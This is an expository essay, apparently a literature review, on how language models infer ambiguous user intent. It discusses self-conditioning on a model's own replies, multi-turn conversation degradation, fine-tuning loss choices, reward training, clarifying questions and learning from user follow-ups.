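As Ortega and colleagues acknowledge, the argument depends on a hidden common cause, without which conditioning and intervening give the same answer. If everyone who replied in the training text had seen only the message, as many strangers on forums do, a rewrite would be no evidence of intent. If one replier in ten is informed and the rest produce a rewrite 34% of the time whatever the writer wants, the model's own rewrite raises its belief in R only from 30% to 35%. Nobody seems to have measured how often repliers on the web know more than the page shows.

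Clear messages also shrink the problem. If the user has written "just the typos, please", there is little left for a reply to reveal.

Transcripts of conversations with AI assistants may help too, because those assistants usually knew only what was in the conversation. A model trained on enough of them could learn that the assistant's replies reveal little about the user. But people may prefer to publish conversations in which the assistant guessed the user's intent correctly, and then the replies would again be correlated with the intent. Ortega and colleagues also warn about putting a model's own text back into its training data, since relearning from it would confirm the model's delusions.

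### Assistants that keep to an early guess

*Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has said the menu is tacos. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured something similar in real models. They split 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming and school mathematics, into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later gives the number of snowballs he needs.

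When instructions were split across several turns, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once, across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original score. On the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the earliest fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi suggest that early answers contain wrong assumptions that the models then rely on too much.

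Ortega's mechanism would produce this pattern. In a textbook, a solution that aims for 50 snowballs almost always comes from someone who read that number in the problem. A model that makes up the number and then conditions on its own solution may treat the number as if the user had supplied it. However, the comparison of early and late answers shows only a correlation, since models may answer early on particular kinds of problem.

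In a more informative test on four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces arrived one at a time, 76.6 when a final message repeated them all, and 90.9 when it received the list at the start. The last two conditions both end with the complete list, so something in the earlier conversation lowered the score by about 14 points. The cause could be the model's own replies or the length and disorder of the conversation. Laban and Hayashi also found that models tend to neglect information from the middle turns.

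In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 103 of the split mathematics problems and replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder, while keeping the user's messages. Accuracy partly recovered, so the replies themselves had caused some of the loss in accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also looked at real conversations, using another language model as a judge. It flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 turns (14.3%) for wrongly carrying over something from earlier replies. The most common type was sticking to an earlier assumption or task despite the user's new instruction. Huang and colleagues then took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge flagged none of these for carry-over. This makes length alone an unlikely cause, but the result is not very surprising, because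 a model can hardly carry over content that is no longer there.

In the real conversations, leaving out all of the model's replies modestly lowered the quality of its answers, but replacing them with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text. This is consistent with the formula for intervention, in which the reply still helps to interpret what the user says next.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. The simulated users in these tests don't object to wrong assumptions and just supply the next piece. Models may take this as confirmation, which would often be correct with real people. Suppose 90% of R users would accept a rewrite without complaint, but only 40% of C users would. If the user doesn't object, the correct belief in R rises from 30% to 49%, and the evidence comes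 entirely from the user. The inference fails in the benchmark because its users don't object whether they are R or C users.

Liu and colleagues improved results by having a second model rewrite the conversation so far as one explicit instruction for the assistant. That would help under either explanation, because it also keeps the earlier replies out of the assistant's input.

Models also repeat outdated content from users. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined errors that ten models made only after a requirement came under discussion. When the original requirement stood and a proposed change was rejected, the rejected proposal appeared in 446 of 748 wrong answers, or 60%. When a new requirement replaced the original, the old one appeared in 201 of 649, or 31%. The counts include mentions in explanations and code comments, so the outdated content did not necessarily cause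 the error. A model that repeats a requirement the user has withdrawn is not treating its own reply as evidence, so a general tendency to reuse earlier text probably explains part of what all these studies found.

So the measurements are consistent with Ortega's mechanism but don't rule out others. Replaying conversations with altered replies also keeps the user's messages fixed, although a real user would have answered a different reply differently. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own experiments. A cleaner test would train one model on artificial conversations in which the replier knows the user's hidden intent, and another on conversations in which the replier doesn't. If Ortega and colleagues are right, only the first model should become more confident about the intent after reading its own reply.

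An assistant can also recover from a wrong guess when nobody knows which mechanism made it persist. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. Every flight it then offers is wrong, and the user's rejection doesn't show which recorded requirement is mistaken. Their system treats each record as possibly mistaken. After the rejection, it works out which intents remain plausible and estimates how likely each record is to have excluded the true one. It then deletes the records most likely to be wrong and asks the user about those it is unsure of.

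In free-form conversations on four subjects, this reduced the average number of extra turns needed to recover by 46–79% compared with the best alternative. The language model that had made the mistakes was much worse at finding them when asked to diagnose the conversation. The system needs a finite list of possible intents, which is easier to draw up for flights than for paragraphs. It also assumes the user's intent never changes, so if someone rejects a flight because they changed their mind, it will look for a misunderstanding that never happened.

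## What fine-tuning and reward training change

Most of the assistants in those experiments had gone through post-training, which can correct a wrong belief about what users want or discard a right one. Fine-tuning on example replies keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the result about its minimum still applies, but to a different collection of text. Training on preferences or rewards replaces that loss with a different objective.

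### New authors for the replies

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair each prompt with a reply they consider good and train the model to predict the reply. Wagner and Abend note that these replies have their own distribution, because the datasets include only helpful ones. A model that minimizes the cross-entropy loss gives each reply the probability it has among the demonstration replies to that prompt. If a fifth of the forum answers to "Can you fix this paragraph?" were sarcastic and none of the demonstrations are, that model no longer gives sarcastic replies to the question.

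In fine-tuning, the model therefore imitates the people who write the demonstrations, usually called annotators, instead of the people who answered questions on the web. In some datasets, other language models write the demonstrations. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) uses three common datasets, including LIMA and Alpaca-Cleaned. LIMA has only 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies, from sources such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Alpaca-Cleaned has 52,000 pairs, and an OpenAI model generated both the prompts and the replies. In *TurnWise* (2026), a study of longer conversations, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B wrote the assistant's turns used to fine-tune a smaller model. A model that matched those turns perfectly would copy how two other models handle ambiguous requests.

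The guarantee also covers only the prompts in the dataset. With 1,000 demonstrations, nearly every request a user sends will be new, and the model's response will depend on how the network generalises.

### Which words the loss counts

As of 2026, fine-tuning still usually averages the loss over the reply's tokens only. The model receives the user's message as input but is not penalized for failing to predict it.

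The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes masking everything except the assistant's turns, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) averages the loss over output tokens only. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does the same for its fine-tuning stage. The practice isn't universal. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely available fine-tuning tool, lists masking as the default when each example consists of a prompt and a completion. For whole conversations, developers have to switch masking on, or the loss includes the users' messages too.

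The model's implied belief about intent comes from its predictions of what the writer says next, and a masked loss never scores those predictions. Suppose a base model gives a narrow remark about spelling a probability of 0.69, which implies a 70% belief that the writer wants the errors corrected (C) and a 30% belief that they want a rewrite (R). After fine-tuning, the probability might still be 0.69, or it might have drifted to 0.4 as a side effect of changes that improved the replies. The fine-tuning loss would be the same either way. Ortega and colleagues' remedy for delusions, by contrast, kept the loss on users' messages.

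Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether masking prompts generally helps. They fine-tuned 525 models, giving prompt tokens and reply tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. The usual setting, 0 for prompts and 1 for replies, did not have the best average over five benchmarks in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. Weighting both at 1, as pretraining does, was best in one pairing. The best weights beat the usual ones by about 6.6% on average, but this compares the best of 35 settings with one fixed setting, so some of the gain is probably luck. The benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, not beliefs about intent. Training on the prompts could improve those beliefs only if real users wrote them, whereas training on the prompts in Alpaca-Cleaned would teach the model to predict requests that another model generated.

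Even the way developers average the loss can change what the ideal model does. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes two stages of fine-tuning. The first averages over all output tokens, and the second gives every conversation equal weight, so each token in a long reply counts for less. Suppose 70% of the demonstration replies to our message are corrections of 100 tokens and 30% are rewrites of 200 tokens. When every token counts equally, the ideal model corrects 70% of the time. When every conversation counts equally, the choice between correcting and rewriting has a weight of 1/100 in the first kind of example and 1/200 in the second. The ideal share of corrections becomes

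$$\frac{0.7/100}{0.7/100 + 0.3/200} = 0.82$$

Neither the users nor the annotators have changed their minds.

### Copying a decision without the doubt behind it

Wagner and Abend distinguish estimating a distribution from giving the best response, and illustrate the difference with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If the training text consists of faithful reports of tosses, an ideal model continues "the coin landed on" with heads 70% of the time. The text could instead consist of predictions by people who know about the bias. Always predicting heads is right 70% of the time, while predicting heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 58% of the time. Sensible people therefore always predict heads. A model that matches their text perfectly gives heads a probability of 1, and cross-entropy has worked as intended here, just as it did with the reports.

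Annotators who answer an ambiguous request have to guess what the user wants. Suppose they all believe, correctly, that 70% of the people who send "Can you fix this paragraph?" want C and 30% want R. If each annotator answers the more likely reading, every demonstration is a correction. A model that minimizes the cross-entropy loss on these demonstrations corrects every time, so its responses don't reflect the annotators' uncertainty.

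Wagner and Abend acknowledge that real annotators choose somewhat randomly even when they are trying to be right, which could preserve a trace of the 70%. Annotators may also disagree. If 80% of them think C is more likely and 20% think R is, the ideal model corrects 80% of the time, but that 80% is the share of annotators who think C is more likely, not the share of users who want corrections.

A lost belief is harder to repair than a wrong one. The formula that corrects for a prior shift turned the model's 70% belief in C into 36.8% for a population in which far fewer people want C. If the developer can see only the model's replies, and every reply is a correction, the formula starts from 100% and returns 100%, whatever the new base rates are.

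Good calibration on trivia after fine-tuning is weak evidence of good calibration about intent. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a model tuned on demonstrations was much better calibrated on questions with known answers than a version trained on preferences. The annotator who writes the reply to a trivia question usually knows the answer or can look it up. The model often can't tell which answer the annotator will give, so it lowers its loss by spreading its probability across answers to reflect its own uncertainty. When a request is ambiguous, the annotator sees the same message as the model and can't look up what the user meant. The model can then predict the annotator's choice with confidence, even though neither of them knows what the user wanted.

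The lost uncertainty matters most when the assistant could also ask a clarifying question or offer both versions. Annotators can preserve some of this uncertainty by writing such replies themselves, which the ideal model will then copy.

### Rewards

Preference and reward training falls outside the guarantee altogether. In a common version, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model to give higher scores to the replies people prefer. They then adjust the assistant to earn high scores. If $r(a)$ is the score of reply $a$, the expected reward is

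$$\sum_a q(a \mid x)\, r(a)$$

Expected reward is an average of the replies' scores, weighted by their probabilities. It can't exceed the highest score, so it is greatest when the model puts all the probability on the best-scoring reply. The linear penalty considered earlier had the same defect, since it was lowest when the model was certain, whatever the true share was.

Wagner and Abend note that developers temper this with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. Let $q_0$ be that version and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

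$$\sum_a q(a \mid x)\, r(a) \;-\; \beta\, D(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

The expression is largest when $q$ equals $q^*(a) = q_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is because the expression equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(q\,\|\,q^*)$, and a KL divergence is never negative. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score.

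Each of the three replies in the earlier table of values is scored by its average value when 70% of senders want C. Correcting scores 0.79, rewriting scores 0.44, and correcting with a suggested rewrite underneath scores 0.87. Suppose the earlier model gives these replies probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, respectively.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Correct only | Rewrite only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
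| Before reward training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

We cannot infer the 70% share of senders who want corrections from any of these rows, because the results depend on $\beta$, which the developer chooses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model corrects 72% of the time, but the closeness to 70% is a coincidence. With no penalty, the final model would be the same for any share between about 22% and 83%, because the combined reply scores highest throughout that range.

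Wagner and Abend conclude that we shouldn't treat the probability of a reply as a measure of confidence, so reports of poor calibration after instruction tuning are, in their view, unsurprising. This seems right for replies, but a developer can still train for good beliefs directly. If the model states a probability that the user wants C, and the developer later learns what the user wanted, a strictly proper score is a good reward. However, ordinary preference data don't contain users' actual intents.

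### Raters who see one reply

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) studied how an earlier generation of assistants handled requests that left out important information. They used a language model to classify 600 English queries sampled from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The model labeled more than 23% of them severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer depends on facts the user hasn't given. One user, for example, asked for places to park near 72nd Street. GPT-4 usually answered such queries directly and seldom asked a clarifying question first.

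Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that the training causes this in two ways. First, annotators may misjudge what users want, or have different tastes. The paper cites evidence that annotators like longer and more detailed replies than users do. Second, annotators tend to rate one reply at a time, and a clarifying question looks unhelpful to someone who doesn't see the rest of the conversation.

To illustrate the second half of the conjecture, suppose the assistant asks whether the user wants only the errors corrected or a full rewrite, and 98% of users answer correctly. With the same values as before, the reply that follows is worth 0.98 on average. If the extra turn lowers the value by 0.05, asking is worth 0.93, which is more than the 0.87 for sending both versions immediately. But a rater who sees only the first turn compares a finished correction with a question that corrects nothing.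 If raters score the question near zero, reward training will stop the assistant from asking it.

Herlihy and colleagues had GPT-4 recommend films to an artificial user with up to four requirements. When GPT-4 asked a question first, it gave no recommendations in the first turn but better ones by the second, especially if the opening request revealed at most one requirement. Instructing it to ask about important missing details also improved the results, so GPT-4 could ask useful questions but didn't do so by default. These results fit the conjecture but don't establish it, because nobody trained two versions of a model, one on single-turn ratings and one on multi-turn ratings, and compared them. The artificial users also answered every question truthfully and never lost patience, and Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that real people will vary in both respects.

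### Training a model to list the readings

An assistant can also handle ambiguity without asking a clarifying question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) trains a model to list up to five readings of a request, each with its own answer. One example is a request for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the two readings need different database queries.

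IntentRL uses reinforcement learning on questions with known sets of valid answers. For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, the share of the valid answers that the model finds. For an unambiguous question, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are valid, which discourages the model from inventing alternatives. The training data doesn't need to include written interpretations or clarifying questions.

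Saparina and Lapata compared this with prompting the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to list readings, and with fine-tuning it on lists. Abg-CoQA contains questions asked about a passage during a conversation, and Ambrosia contains requests for database queries. AmbiQT also involves database queries, but the researchers used it only to test models trained on Ambrosia. The table gives full coverage, the percentage of ambiguous questions for which a model found every valid answer.

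| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, 4B | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 4B | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| IntentRL, 4B | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 |
| Prompting, 235B | 45.5 | 18.3 | 38.2 |

On Abg-CoQA, fine-tuning made coverage worse than prompting alone, because the model learned to commit to a single answer. On Ambrosia it helped a great deal, but almost none of the gain carried over to AmbiQT. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model patterns specific to one dataset, while reward training taught it something more general. A larger model did not make up for the lack of training. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort reached 16.0% on Ambrosia with the same prompt, although unlike IntentRL it had not been trained on that dataset.

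IntentRL tends to treat questions as ambiguous partly because its training data overrepresents ambiguous ones. Only about one in nine of the Abg-CoQA training questions is ambiguous, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the others three to one. Without this step, full coverage fell to 15.5% on Abg-CoQA and 9.2% on Ambrosia, while precision rose above 80%. The three-to-one ratio was chosen for training and doesn't estimate how often users ask ambiguous questions. The trained model also listed too many answers to unambiguous Abg-CoQA questions, where only 40.7% of its answers were valid, about the same as with prompting.

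In an appendix, Saparina and Lapata report a test that bears on implied beliefs. If a model were unsure which reading a user meant, its replies to the same question should vary when sampled repeatedly. They gave the untrained Qwen model ordinary instructions that didn't mention ambiguity and drew one, five or ten independent answers. Full coverage on Abg-CoQA was 10.6% with one answer, 17.9% with five and 18.7% with ten. On Ambrosia it was zero in all three cases. They conclude that the model's output distribution doesn't inherently capture ambiguity.

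That is a fair description of the replies this model gives in normal use, but the sampling settings may hide some of its uncertainty. Saparina and Lapata used a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates differences between probabilities, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. Suppose a single token decides between two readings, and the model gives them 75% and 25%. The temperature changes this to 83% and 17%. The first reading now exceeds 80% alone, so the second never appears. The model had also been post-trained. We would expect training on decisions and rewards to produce such narrow replies, but we can't tell whether post-training caused them without running the same test on the base model.

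A model can also list all the valid readings without estimating how often users mean each one. The recall reward gives every valid answer the same credit, so a list containing C and R earns the full reward whether the split among users is 70 to 30 or 99 to 1. The list is still useful because users can pick their own reading from it, but an assistant that can act on only one reading can't use the list to decide which.

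The same caution applies to consistency. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) defines a model as understanding intent if it responds alike to different wordings of one intent and differently to different intents. Among the five Llama and Gemma models tested, the larger ones usually did better, though often only modestly. Because the definition assigns a single intent to each prompt, it can't represent a message that 70% of senders mean one way and 30% another.

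### Learning from what users say next

Developers can avoid the problem with single-turn ratings by rating a reply on the conversation it leads to. Saparina and Lapata mention several attempts at this from 2025. Michael Zhang and colleagues modelled future turns to train language models to ask clarifying questions.

ACT, by Maximillian Chen and colleagues, trains a model on preferences to ask when a request is ambiguous and answer directly when it isn't. On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL's final answers were closer to the reference answers than ACT's, with similarity scores of 83.0 and 75.1. The two methods used different underlying models, so this doesn't show that listing works better than asking.

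A model that asks a good clarifying question must also answer well after the user replies, and *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies that answer as the remaining bottleneck. In the paper, GPT-4o simulates the user and is given the reference clarifying question and the response to it. If the model being tested asks something else, the simulated user replies only that the question is irrelevant. A real user would often say more, or might not know the answer.

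Conversations with real users are the best argument for post-training because they contain evidence that web text lacks, namely how the assistant's own users respond to what it did. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), on reinforcement learning from user conversations, finds that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations, the user tries again and explains what was wrong or missing. *PersonaForge* (2026) finds explicit corrections in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools.

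*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns such follow-ups into a training signal without any human ratings. Let $x$ be the request, $y$ the assistant's reply and $o$ the user's next message. The same model scores each token of the reply twice, once with the follow-up in view and once without it:

$$\ln q(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \ln q(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet. The assistant says "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. When the objection is added to the model's context, the extra words should become much less likely, which gives them a negative score, while "YES" should stay about as likely as before. For our message, suppose the model gives a rewrite a probability of 30%, which falls to 2% when "I just wanted the typos fixed" is added to the context. The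 rewrite's score is $\ln(0.02/0.30)$, or −2.7, and training makes rewrites less likely for the next person who sends the same request.

This resembles the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues proposed. The user responds to the model's own reply, and the model with hindsight takes the place of the expert who knows the intent. It is an imperfect substitute because its information about the intent is limited to what the user chose to say.

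Many users don't say whether a response satisfied them. Positive feedback makes up 1.25% of the WildChat messages, while new requests make up 40.4%, and a user who moves on to a new request may be satisfied or may have given up. With the acceptance rates assumed earlier, 90% for R users and 40% for C users, 55% of users would not object if an assistant rewrote everyone's paragraph. A developer who counted silence as approval would conclude that 55% wanted a rewrite, when only 30% did.
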